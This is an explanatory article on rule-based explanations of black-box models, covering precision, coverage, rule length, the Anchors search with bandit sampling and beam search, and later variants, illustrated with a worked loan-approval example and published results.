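# Explanation rules with several conditions: rule length, precision and comprehensibility

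## What an explanation rule is and how to measure it

People can see the inputs and outputs of many machine-learning models, but the models are too complicated for them to follow what happens in between. Researchers call such models black boxes. For example, a bank's credit model may add up the votes of several hundred decision trees, and a program that sorts film reviews may run on a neural network with millions of numerical weights. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) treat an explanation as an interface between people and the model that has to be both an accurate stand-in for the model and understandable to people.

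An explanation rule is one such interface. It pairs a list of tests on the input with an output of the model, as in "IF income is high AND there is no past default THEN the model approves". Each test is a condition, and AND means the rule applies only if the input passes every test. Decision trees contain rules of the same form, since each path from root to leaf is a list of tests that ends in an output. Other logical forms exist, such as OR or "at least three of these five conditions", but Guidotti and colleagues note that rule-extraction methods typically use only conditions joined by AND.

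A global explanation describes the whole model, while a local one covers a single prediction, such as why the model refused a particular applicant. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced a well-known method for finding local rules, explains a model that predicts which Lending Club loans will turn out bad, meaning late payment or default. One rule has a single condition: if the borrower's FICO score (an American credit score) is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan. In the middle of the range, the score alone doesn't determine the prediction, so another rule adds a second condition: if the score is between 649 and 699 AND the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000, the model predicts a good loan.

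*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) points out that a set of rules can serve as a global model, while the individual rule that applies to an example serves as a local explanation of it.

### Rules about a model and rules about the world

An explanation rule describes what the model predicts, such as a bad loan, and makes no claim about whether the loan actually goes bad. *PREF-XAI* (2026), a paper on fitting rule explanations to the preferences of individual users, defines a rule as a conjunction of conditions paired with the model's predicted decision. The input's true label has a separate symbol and is not part of the rule. Guidotti and colleagues make the same distinction for whole rule sets. They measure accuracy against real outcomes and fidelity against the black box's outputs, so a rule set can have perfect fidelity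 to a model that is often wrong.

The two readings are easy to confuse, and confusing them can do harm. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be rearrested. One rule has five conditions: if the person is male, is black, has one to five prior offences, is unmarried and committed a crime that was not against property, the model predicts rearrest. They judge the model unfair for bail decisions because race and gender feature so prominently in its rules. Someone who read the same rule as a finding about black men would repeat the model's bias instead of recognising it.

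Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) observe that interpretability methods describe how models behave, whereas scientists care about a model only as a way to learn about the phenomenon behind it. They set out how to design methods that give insight into both. An ordinary explanation rule describes only the model. Even if the model approves 94% of the applicants who satisfy a rule, the share of them who would repay could be almost anything.

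### Precision, coverage, support and length

Write *f* for the model, *y* for the output named in the rule, and *A* for the rule itself, with *A*(*z*) = 1 when an input *z* meets all the conditions and 0 otherwise. Let *D* be the distribution from which the inputs come. Then

$$\text{precision}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big(f(z) = y \;\mid\; A(z) = 1\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim D}\big(A(z) = 1\big)$$

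Precision is how often the model gives the rule's stated output *y* on inputs that satisfy the rule. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Nobody can compute either exactly for an arbitrary black box, so one estimates them by running the model on *N* sampled inputs. If *n* of them satisfy the rule and the model gives *y* on *k* of those *n*, the estimates are *k*/*n* for precision and *n*/*N* for coverage.

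Both numbers depend on *D*. In local methods, *D* is usually a perturbation distribution of altered versions of the explained input. For film reviews, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the words that the rule mentions and replace others with random words of the same part of speech; for tables, they draw from a validation dataset. If hardly anyone in the pool has ever defaulted, the condition "no past default" will exclude hardly anyone and will seem to add little to the rule's precision, even if a past default makes the model's prediction much less favourable.

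Support is the number of available data rows that satisfy the rule, which is to say coverage before the division. It matters because a percentage hides how much evidence lies behind it: the model may approve 3 applicants out of 3 or 300 out of 300, and the measured precision is 100% both times. Data miners were using closely related measures on shopping baskets long before anyone explained black boxes with them. In the textbook chapter *Association Analysis*, support tells how often a rule is applicable to a dataset, and confidence, the counterpart of precision, tells how often the conclusion appears in the rows that meet the conditions. (Some authors count towards support only the rows in which the conclusion holds as well, so it pays to check.)

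Rule length, written |*A*|, is the number of conditions joined by AND. The count depends on how ranges are treated. The second Lending Club rule has length two if a range such as "between 649 and 699" counts as one condition, and length four if each bound counts separately. *PREF-XAI* uses the first convention, allowing a single elementary condition to place a feature in an interval.

### A loan model on 1,000 inputs

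Suppose the model approves 500 of 1,000 sampled loan applications. The table gives the counts for several candidate rules, all ending in "THEN the model approves". If the applications are rows of a real data file, the third column also gives each rule's support.

| Conditions | Length | Inputs that satisfy them | Coverage | Approvals among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 50% |
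| high income | 1 | 400 | 40% | 320 | 80% |
| high income, no past default | 2 | 250 | 25% | 235 | 94% |
| high income, no past default, two years in the job | 3 | 150 | 15% | 147 | 98% |
| high income, rents | 2 | 100 | 10% | 70 | 70% |

Adding a condition to a rule lowers its coverage, or leaves it unchanged if every input the rule covers already meets the new condition. Any applicant who passes three tests has also passed the first two, so the longer rule applies to a subset of the inputs that satisfy the shorter one. In *Introduction to Data Mining*, Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004) call this the anti-monotone property of support, which means that a set of requirements never has more support than any of its subsets.

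Precision, by contrast, can rise or fall when a condition is added. Adding "no past default" raises it from 80% to 94%, while adding "rents" lowers it from 80% to 70%. Both resulting rules have two conditions, so you can't tell from length alone which is more precise.

Each gain in precision also excludes some applicants whom the model approves. High income alone leaves 80 exceptions, applicants who satisfy the rule but whom the model refuses. Adding "no past default" removes 65 exceptions but also excludes 85 approvals, about 1.3 for each exception removed. The third condition removes only 12 more exceptions and excludes another 88 approvals, more than seven for each exception. A rule has fewer exceptions left to remove as its precision approaches 100%, though returns don't have to diminish like this.

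The rule with no conditions, in the top row of the table, applies to everyone and has a precision of 50%, the model's overall approval rate, so the 80% precision of "high income" is a real gain. If the model had approved 800 of the 1,000 applications, "high income" at 80% would add nothing. *Formal and Computational Properties of the Confidence Boost of Association Rules* (2011) turns this comparison into a test. It divides a rule's confidence by the confidence of rival rules that have the same conditions or fewer and a conclusion at least as strong, including the rule with no conditions, and recommends discarding any rule whose ratio is 1 or less. The rule with "rents" is much more precise than the rule with no conditions, but its ratio to the one-condition rule is 70/80, or 0.875, so it fails the test, and a reader who has the one-condition rule is better off without it.

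### Why a condition can raise or lower precision

Take a rule *A* and a possible extra condition *c*. Every input that satisfies *A* either meets *c* or fails it, so the approvals under *A* are the approvals with *c* plus the approvals without it. Dividing by the number of inputs that satisfy *A* gives

$$\text{precision}(A) = w \cdot \text{precision}(A \text{ AND } c) + (1-w) \cdot \text{precision}(A \text{ AND NOT } c)$$

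where *w* is the share of the inputs satisfying *A* that also meet *c*. The precision of the shorter rule is a weighted average of the precisions of its two extensions.

In the example, 250 of the 400 high-income applicants have no past default, and the model approves 94% of them. It approves 85 of the 150 who have defaulted, or about 56.7%. The weighted average is 0.625 × 94% + 0.375 × 56.7%, which is 80%. If we split the same 400 applicants by whether they rent, the model approves 70% of the 100 tenants and about 83.3% of the 300 others. The weighted average is then 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 83.3%, which is also 80%.

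An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if adding a condition to a rule raises its precision, adding the negation must lower it, and the other way round. If the condition and its negation give equal precision, adding the condition leaves precision unchanged and the rule only loses coverage.

Adding a condition that nearly everyone in the group meets can't make an imprecise rule precise. The high-income rule covers 400 people, 320 of them approved, and an added condition can only remove people from that group. To raise precision from 80% to 94%, the condition must cut the group to 340 or fewer, because even if all 320 approvals remain, 320 out of 341 is already below 94%.

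Each condition in a local rule must also be true of the input being explained. Adding "does not rent" would raise the high-income rule's precision to 83.3%, but that condition can't help explain a tenant's approval. *MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), a paper on speeding up the Anchors method, states that coverage decreases and precision increases as the number of conditions grows. The claim about coverage follows from the definitions, but the one about precision describes a search that keeps the most precise candidate at each step, and even then precision increases only if an available condition improves it.

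The weighted-average identity is exact when conditions only filter a fixed pool of inputs, as in the table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who first proposed anchors in the short paper *Nothing Else Matters*, instead sampled whole rows from the dataset "except for the features constrained" by the rule, which they held fixed. If a rule requires no past default, a sampled applicant with a default is changed to have none and keeps the rest of the record. The inputs for the longer rule are then no longer a subset of those for the shorter rule, and the identity may not hold exactly when features are correlated.

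### The rule that lists every feature

A rule can be precise without being useful if it simply lists every feature of the input. A rule that names the applicant's exact income, age, job, address and everything else on the form applies only to that applicant. The only output it covers is the one being explained, so its precision is 100%, provided the model always gives the same output for the same input. Its coverage in the sample of 1,000 would be 0.1%. Ribeiro and colleagues called such a rule "perfectly precise (yet useless)" in 2016. The reader already knows the output and learns nothing about which features made a difference.

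Real inputs can come close to this. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from a census dataset, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The predicted probability for one man is 0.57, close to the boundary between the two outputs, so almost any change to his record flips the prediction. The rule they found for him uses nine of his 12 features, including his age band, schooling, occupation, race and country. They concede that it generalizes poorly and gives little insight beyond the fact that he is near the boundary. That fact is worth knowing, but stating it takes far fewer than nine conditions.

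### Coverage, precision and effort

So a rule needs more than one score. Ribeiro and colleagues named three in 2016, defined from the reader's point of view. Coverage is how often people think they can predict what the model will do, and precision is how accurate those predictions are. Effort is the work of interpreting the explanation or using it to make a prediction. The counted versions of coverage and precision match these definitions only if the reader applies the rule without mistakes and doesn't guess when its conditions aren't met.

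Effort is harder to measure because it can't be computed from the model's outputs. The 2016 paper uses length as a proxy and looks for the shortest rule that reaches a required precision. In 2018 the same researchers instead looked for the rule with the largest coverage at the required precision, noting that short rules are likely to have high coverage anyway. But some short rules cover few cases. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 applicants have a guarantor and the model approves all 40. For a high-income applicant with a guarantor, a clean credit history and two years in the job, the best rule under the 2016 objective is the single condition "has a guarantor". Under the 2018 objective, the best rule is the three-condition rule from the table, which has 98% precision and applies to 150 people.

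Current work still uses these measures. *MiSS* (2026), a method for explaining models that classify three-dimensional shapes, has substantially higher precision than the rule-based alternatives on one standard dataset but lower coverage than Anchors, so both measures are needed to compare them. *NeuroRule* (2026), which turns neural networks into rule sets, measures conciseness by the total number of conditions and treats a lower count as more explainable. Guidotti and colleagues consider size a rough approximation of complexity. For an ordered list of rules, where a reader stops at the first rule that applies, they suggest that the average number of conditions checked per case may reflect complexity better than the total. Fürnkranz and colleagues doubt that shorter rules are always more interpretable, a question that only tests with human readers can settle.

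## Building a rule one condition at a time

A local rule can use any combination of conditions that are true of the explained input. An input with 12 features allows 2¹², or 4,096, rules even if each feature supplies only one condition, and a review of 20 words allows more than a million. Ribeiro and colleagues designed their 2018 method, Anchors, to examine a small part of these rules. It starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and concentrates its calls to the model on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart.

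### The goal of the search

Among the rules that are precise enough, Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage. Since sampling gives only an estimate of precision, the requirement is a probabilistic one:

$$\max_{A}\ \text{coverage}(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad \Pr\big(\text{precision}(A) \ge \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here *A* is any rule that is true of the explained input, and a rule that passes this test is called an anchor. The threshold τ is the minimum precision the rule must have, and δ is the allowed chance that a less precise rule passes because of lucky samples. The published settings are τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05.

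If the model gives the same output on 97% of all altered inputs, the rule with no conditions already passes, and no other rule can have higher coverage, since it covers 100% of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the rule matching the input exactly is always an anchor, so the search always ends.

That last guarantee can fail when software sorts numbers into bins. *Anchor tabular*, part of Seldon's documentation for the open-source implementation Alibi, gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as the default boundaries. A condition on income then covers about a quarter of all applicants, and the model may not give them all the same prediction. Even a rule with a condition on every feature can therefore miss the precision threshold, in which case the software returns the failing rule with the highest coverage. Users should check the reported precision before calling the result an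 anchor.

### Adding the best condition at each step

The simplest version of the method is greedy. At each step it tries every available condition and adds the one that gives the highest precision, until the rule passes. In the loan example, the model approves an applicant who rents, has a high income, has no past default and has been in the job for two years. The search runs as follows.

| Step | Candidate rule | Precision |
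|---|---|---|
| 1 | high income | 80% |
| 1 | no past default | 65% |
| 1 | two years in the job | 60% |
| 1 | rents | 40% |
| 2 | high income, no past default | 94% |
| 2 | high income, two years in the job | 89% |
| 2 | high income, rents | 70% |
| 3 | high income, no past default, two years in the job | 98% |

High income is the best condition at the first step. Adding "no past default" gives the best rule at the second step, but its precision of 94% is just below the 95% threshold, so the search adds a third condition, reaches 98% and stops. With 12 conditions to choose from, a greedy search tests at most 12 + 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 78 of the 4,096 possible rules.

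The program estimates each rule's precision on altered inputs that still meet the rule's conditions. For tables, Alibi's sampler draws training records that match the applicant being explained on the features in the rule, and it can replace values in records that don't match. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the picture into patches, keep the patches named in the rule and cover the rest with another picture. They admit that the resulting images are quite unrealistic.

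They also considered generating one very large dataset of altered inputs and running an existing rule-finding program on it. They rejected the idea because it would take too many calls to the model, especially for text.

### Deciding which candidate to sample next

Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate would be wasteful. A few dozen are enough to see that "rents" won't be chosen in the first step, while two rules with 94% and 89% precision take more samples to separate. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate rule is a machine. Playing it means drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule, and the result is 1 if the model repeats its original output and 0 if not. The goal is only to identify the best machine, so winnings along the way don't matter.

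The procedure they use, KL-LUCB, comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It works like this:

1. Sample each candidate some number of times (100 by default in Alibi) and compute its observed precision, with a lower and an upper bound on the true value.
2. Call the candidate with the highest observed precision the leader. Of the others, call the one with the highest upper bound the challenger.
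3. If the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε, stop and choose the leader.
4. Otherwise, sample both again, update their bounds and go back to step 2.

The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are:

$$\text{kl}(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If a candidate has observed precision *p* after *n* samples, its bounds enclose every value *q* for which *n* · kl(*p*, *q*) is at most β. The value of β depends on the number of candidates, the number of rounds so far and δ. This example uses β = 5. After 130 samples each, the lower bound for "high income" is 67.6% and the upper bound for "no past default" is 77.2%. The two ranges still overlap by 9.7 percentage points, but this is within the published tolerance of ε = 0.1, or ten points, so sampling stops and "high income" is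 chosen.

The tolerance reduces the number of samples needed but weakens the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. At the second step of the loan example, the 89% rule is five points behind the 94% rule, so choosing it would also satisfy the guarantee. This mistake would be harmless because the search could add "no past default" next and reach the same three conditions. In other cases, a wrong choice leaves an unnecessary condition in the rule.

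Once the procedure has chosen a rule, sampling continues until both bounds lie above τ or both lie below it. This takes more samples when the rule's precision is closer to the threshold. With β still at 5, confirming that the 98% rule exceeds 95% takes about 412 samples, while rejecting the 94% rule takes about 5,040. Alibi adds a margin around the required precision, set to 0.05 by default in Seldon's *anchor base*. Close cases then need fewer samples, but the bounds no longer have to clear the threshold itself.

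In their 2016 precursor to Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues compared conditions using Hoeffding bounds, which are equally wide at every precision. Confirming the 98% rule with Hoeffding bounds would take about 2,778 samples, instead of 412 with KL bounds. The advantage of KL bounds is largest near 0% and 100%. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) notes that the two approaches may not differ much when all the rates are well away from both. Anchors benefits from KL bounds because much of its sampling is at precisions above 90%.

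### Keeping several rules in play

A greedy search can't undo a bad choice, and it ignores coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues address both problems with a beam search, which keeps the *B* best rules at each step instead of one (*B* = 10 in the published setting). Each round extends every rule in the beam by every unused condition, and a version of KL-LUCB picks the *B* most precise of the resulting rules. The program then checks which of these pass the threshold and stores the anchor with the highest coverage so far.

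For the earlier applicant with a guarantor, a greedy search would choose "has a guarantor" at the first step and stop because its precision is 100%. A beam search of width ten records that rule as an anchor with 4% coverage but also keeps "high income" as a candidate. Two steps later, it reaches the rule with 98% precision, which becomes the new best anchor because its coverage is 15%.

From then on, the program can discard any candidate that covers 15% of inputs or less. Adding conditions never raises coverage, so no rule built from such a candidate could cover more than 15%. Apart from sampling error in the coverage estimates, this pruning never discards a candidate that could lead to a better rule. The search ends when no candidates are left.

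The search can find an anchor with higher coverage than the first one only if the beam is wider than one. With a single rule in the beam, every candidate after the first anchor extends that anchor and can't have higher coverage, so the search returns the first anchor it finds, whatever its stated objective. Alibi's default beam width is one, both for tables and, according to Seldon's *anchor text*, for text.

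| Setting | Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | Alibi, text | Alibi, tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Tolerance between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Allowed chance of error | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Beam width | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops at the first anchor | no | yes | no |

The parameter names differ between the paper and the software, which can mislead anyone using both. In Alibi, `tau` is the tolerance between candidates and `threshold` is the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues generated each explanation in a few seconds to a few minutes with their own settings. They left the question of how much the results depend on those settings to future work.

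### When no single condition helps

Building a rule one condition at a time assumes that a good pair contains at least one condition that looks good alone. That isn't always so. Suppose a model approves applicants who have exactly one of two features, a joint application and an existing mortgage. This is an exclusive-or. With 250 applicants in each group, the approvals are:

| | Existing mortgage | No existing mortgage |
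|---|---|---|
| **Joint application** | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| **Single application** | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 |

A joint applicant without a mortgage satisfies both the rule "joint application" and the rule "no existing mortgage". Each rule has a precision of 50%, the same as the model's overall approval rate, so neither condition seems to matter on its own. Together they give a precision of 100% and cover a quarter of all applicants.

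Decision trees have the same weakness when they grow one split at a time. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) illustrates this with exclusive-or data. Splitting on either feature alone leaves the two classes balanced, but looking two splits ahead can recover the pattern.

A greedy rule search may still find both useful conditions by chance. Suppose the applicant's record has ten more conditions, all irrelevant, so that 12 candidates tie at 50% precision and sampling noise decides which one is added. Once the search adds one useful condition, adding the other at the next step raises precision to 100%. If the order is random, an average of 3.3 irrelevant conditions are added first, so the finished rule has an average of 5.3 conditions instead of the two it needs. If each irrelevant condition holds for half of the applicants, three of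 them cut coverage from 25% to about 3%. The search could do worse on real data, because a condition with a weak effect of its own would beat both useful ones at the first step every time.

With 12 tied conditions, a beam of ten discards only two. The chance that those two are the useful pair is 1 in 66, so the beam nearly always finds the two-condition rule. With 100 tied conditions, as in a long review, it loses both useful ones at the first step about 81% of the time. A beam protects against an early mistake as long as the right partial rule ranks near the top, but it can't pick out the useful conditions when they score the same as the rest. Testing every pair would solve the problem, but 100 conditions form 4,950 pairs.

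Interactions among more features are harder to find one condition at a time. *Constructing Complexity-efficient Features in XCS with Tree-based Rule Conditions* (2020) tests learners that evolve rules on a problem whose answer depends on whether an even number of 11 bits are on. Every inaccurate rule for this problem is right exactly half the time, even if it is almost correct. One or two of the 30 runs of the new systems always got stuck at 50%.

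A beam can also fill up with similar rules. If ten rare conditions all have a precision of 100%, they take all ten places and push out "high income". *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), which is about learning rules from data, describes a search that avoids this by grouping candidates by how much coverage each one loses and keeping the best of each group, so a few broad rules remain after the early steps. Widening the beam instead can take a lot of computation. *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) gives an example with records of finished tic-tac-toe games, where a search would have to track more than 100 alternatives to find the best list of rules.

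### The broadest rule or the shortest one

Like the 2016 precursor, the default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor rather than the one with the broadest coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of Anchors on text, gives two practical reasons. Coverage can take a lot of computation, and the person explaining a prediction often has no collection of texts to measure it on.

For text, the same rule can meet both goals. Alibi's default sampler replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half of the time. If we measure coverage on inputs altered in this way, any one-word rule covers 50% of them, any two-word rule 25% and any three-word rule 12.5%, so the shortest anchor is also the broadest. On real reviews, the shortest anchor may not be the broadest, because a rule with one rare word may apply to fewer reviews than a rule with two common words. The same can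 happen in tables, as with the applicant with a guarantor.

Several rules of the same length may meet the precision threshold. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes an exhaustive version that keeps the rules above the threshold, then the shortest of those, then the most precise of the shortest, breaking any remaining tie at random. The default implementation doesn't necessarily return the most precise of the shortest anchors. If two one-word anchors have precisions of 96% and 99%, it may return either.

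### Results from 2018

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated users. They trained three kinds of model (logistic regression, 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network) on three datasets covering income, rearrest and Lending Club loans. The program generated a rule for each input in a validation set and applied it to a separate test set. A simulated user predicted the model's output whenever the rule applied and otherwise made no prediction.

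The researchers compared anchors with LIME, an earlier method of theirs that approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum of features. A LIME explanation doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to, so they simulated one user who applied it to every input and another who applied it only when the weighted sum gave a probability above a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off to match the anchors' precision.

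| Dataset | Model | Anchor precision | Precision of LIME applied to everything | Anchor coverage | Coverage of LIME with a tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
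| Rearrest | boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Rearrest | neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans | boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchor precision ranges from 93.4% to 99.7%. High precision is expected because the search rejects any rule whose estimated precision is below 95%, but these results also show that rules built on altered inputs carried over fairly well to real ones. Coverage varies much more, from 1.1% to 28.6%. A rule for the neural network on the rearrest data applies to about one new person in 90.

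At matched precision, anchors covered more than LIME in four of the nine cases. The comparison gave LIME an advantage, because the researchers tuned its cut-off on the test set, which no real user could do. Simulated users also never misread a rule, so these figures don't measure effort. A study with 26 people, described later, examined effort.

### Making the search cheaper

Making thousands of model calls per explanation is practical when each call takes a fraction of a millisecond, but it becomes a problem with a large language model. Yu and colleagues found that Anchors took an average of 513 seconds to explain one prediction by an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model about the sentiment of a film review.

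MAnchors saves work by reusing unfinished rules. While Anchors explains an input, MAnchors stores an intermediate rule with a precision of about 80%, which is general enough to be useful for other inputs. When a similar input arrives, the program retrieves the stored rule and replaces each condition with the closest match in the new input. A rule that required the word "best" might now require "nice". The usual search then adds conditions until the rule reaches 95% precision. If nothing similar is stored, Anchors runs from the beginning.

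| Task | Model | Anchors | MAnchors | Speedup | Fewer samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | random forest | 8.51 s | 4.02 s | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 s | 0.12 s | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 1.76× | 46% |
| Sentiment | random forest | 32.10 s | 18.92 s | 1.69× | 32% |
| Sentiment | Llama 3 (8B) | 513.06 s | 58.70 s | 8.74× | 87% |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.34 s | 31.91 s | 1.92× | 47% |

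The speedup is largest where it is most needed. On Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, it was 4.56× for one text dataset and 2.91× for another. But for Llama, the average rule grew from 4.34 conditions to 5.39, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues attribute this to some conditions in the retrieved rule suiting the new input poorly, so that the search has to add others to compensate. They remove conditions that contribute little before the search resumes, but evidently not all of them. They describe understandability as relatively stable, though a reader has about one more condition to check in a typical rule.

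They give δ as 0.6 and call it the default for Anchors, but the 2018 paper used 0.05. Under their own definition, a δ of 0.6 requires only a 40% probability that a rule reaches the threshold.

Explaining many inputs can take less computation if the user wants a summary and doesn't need each explanation to be exact. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, look for the words that most often act as one-word anchors across a whole collection. Running the released Anchors code on 10,000 documents took almost two days, and still more than an hour after they had optimised it. Their version skips words that can no longer reach the top of the list, which alone saves 30% to 40% of the running time. It also lowers the precision threshold for a word that has often been an anchor before, so it needs fewer samples to decide whether the word is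 an anchor. Altogether, the computation ran up to 30 times faster, with a very mild loss of quality in the final list. Yu and colleagues object that the method doesn't speed up the explanation of a single input and that it relaxes the precision requirement.

### Choosing all the conditions at once

Faster sampling doesn't help with an exclusive-or, because the search still adds conditions one at a time. Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, instead set a maximum number of conditions, *k*, and use a constraint solver to search for the best rule within that limit. The solver receives a sample of altered inputs with the model's outputs, and a yes-or-no variable for each condition. Because it evaluates conditions in combination, it can find the two useful conditions in an exclusive-or even though neither is useful alone.

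The solver doesn't minimise the rule's exceptions alone. It treats the rule as a small classifier that approves whoever meets the conditions and refuses everyone else, and it counts every disagreement with the model. On the loan example the counts are:

| Conditions | Refused applicants the rule covers | Approved applicants it leaves out | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 0 | 500 |
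| high income | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| high income, no past default | 15 | 265 | 280 |
| high income, no past default, two years in the job | 3 | 353 | 356 |

Of these four rules, the solver would select "high income", which has a precision of 80%, even if it were allowed three conditions. Anchors with a threshold of 95% would select the longest rule. Koriche and colleagues also tried a reduced version that counts only the refused applicants the rule covers, and this version would select the same rule as Anchors.

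They prove that, averaged over random inputs, a rule's error (one minus its precision) is no greater than its rate of disagreement. With enough samples, the solver's rule comes close to the lowest disagreement rate possible for *k* conditions. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to *k* and only with the logarithm of the number of features. They warn that this average guarantee may fail for a particular input.

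The comparison used neural networks trained on 25 tabular datasets, with at most five conditions per rule. The full version had an error under 20% on 20 datasets and under 10% on nine, and it had a lower error than Anchors on all 25. On census income data, its error was 19%, against 24% for the reduced version and 44% for Anchors. But the full version took much longer. On 15 datasets its average time reached the 60-second limit, when the solver returned the best rule it had found. Anchors needed less than a second per explanation. The reduced version came close to the full one on 11 datasets, often within a few seconds.

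The set-up probably explains part of the gap. Koriche and colleagues report that their Anchors runs sometimes produced a rule for a different output from the one the model gave. They blame this for Anchors' poor results on datasets such as credit approval, where the error was 97%. The 2018 definition excludes such rules because it always measures precision against the model's output on the input being explained. They also give a tolerance of 99% and a precision of 99.5% as the recommended settings, but the published values are 0.1 and 0.95. They measured error on uniformly random combinations of binary features, many of which may not describe a possible applicant.

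The comparison between the two solver versions avoids the first two problems. In that comparison, the full version had the lower error on 23 of the 25 datasets, even though only the reduced version concentrates on exceptions. A likely reason is that a rule covering few samples can have no exceptions by luck. Five binary conditions hold for about one in 32 uniformly random inputs, or about 31 of the 1,000 samples. Counting the approvals a rule leaves out, as the full version does, steers the solver towards rules supported by more samples.

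## Setting the precision threshold and checking it on new inputs

Anchors adds conditions to a rule until its precision reaches the threshold τ, so the choice of τ indirectly determines how many conditions the reader has to check. In the loan example, three common thresholds lead to three different rules.

| Threshold τ | Rule for approval | Conditions | Coverage | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
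| 0.80 | high income | 1 | 40% | 80 of 400 |
| 0.90 | high income, no past default | 2 | 25% | 15 of 250 |
| 0.95 | high income, no past default, two years in the job | 3 | 15% | 3 of 150 |

Raising the threshold τ from 0.80 to 0.95 triples the length of the rule and cuts its coverage from 40% to 15%, but it also reduces the share of exceptions from one in five to one in 50. These changes come in jumps because the search can only add whole conditions. Every threshold from just above 0.80 up to 0.94 gives the same two-condition rule, while raising τ from 0.94 to 0.95 adds a third condition and lowers coverage by ten percentage points. It is therefore worth running the search at several thresholds before choosing one.

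The threshold also limits how broad any rule can be. A rule's coverage multiplied by its precision is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule and receive the output *y*. That can't be more than the share of all inputs that receive *y*, so a rule that meets the threshold has

$$\text{coverage}(A) \le \frac{\Pr(f(z)=y)}{\tau}$$

If a model approves half of all applicants, a rule for approval with 95% precision could in principle cover up to 52.6% of them. If a model flags 2% of payments as fraud, a rule for fraud with the same precision can cover at most about 2.1% of payments. If each condition halves the group, a rule that narrow needs at least six conditions. This limit is one reason why predictions of very rare classes may need long anchors, as Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2018.

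### What stricter thresholds cost in experiments

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) measured the effect on census income data. Their tool, also called REASONX, trains a small decision tree to imitate the black box and explains an input by the path that input follows through the tree. They compared its rules with anchors on 100 test inputs, at three levels of required confidence.

| Method | Required confidence | Inputs explained | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
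|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 0.80 | 100% | 1.62 | 88.7% | 23.4% |
| Anchors | 0.90 | 100% | 1.72 | 89.3% | 22.5% |
| Anchors | 0.95 | 100% | 2.66 | 93.0% | 17.4% |
| REASONX, tree depth 3 | 0.80 | 81% | 2.98 | 96.4% | 60.7% |
| REASONX, tree depth 3 | 0.90 | 76% | 2.97 | 97.4% | 64.5% |
| REASONX, tree depth 3 | 0.95 | 70% | 2.97 | 97.9% | 69.4% |
| REASONX, tree depth 5 | 0.95 | 76% | 4.00 | 98.8% | 60.2% |

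For anchors, raising the required precision from 0.80 to 0.90 added only a tenth of a condition on average. Raising it again to 0.95 added almost one more condition and reduced coverage by five points. The anchors' average precision was below the required level at both 0.90 and 0.95, so users can't assume they will get the precision they ask for.

REASONX returns fewer answers as the requirement gets stricter, which is how State and colleagues explain why its coverage rises despite the trade-off. Their tool returns no rule when the imitation tree isn't confident enough, so the average includes only the easier inputs. Anchors had to explain all 100 inputs, so any comparison of average length or coverage should also give the share of inputs explained. A deeper tree explains more inputs, but its rules are longer. At a required confidence of 0.95, going from three levels to five raises the share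 explained from 70% to 76% and adds one condition to the average rule.

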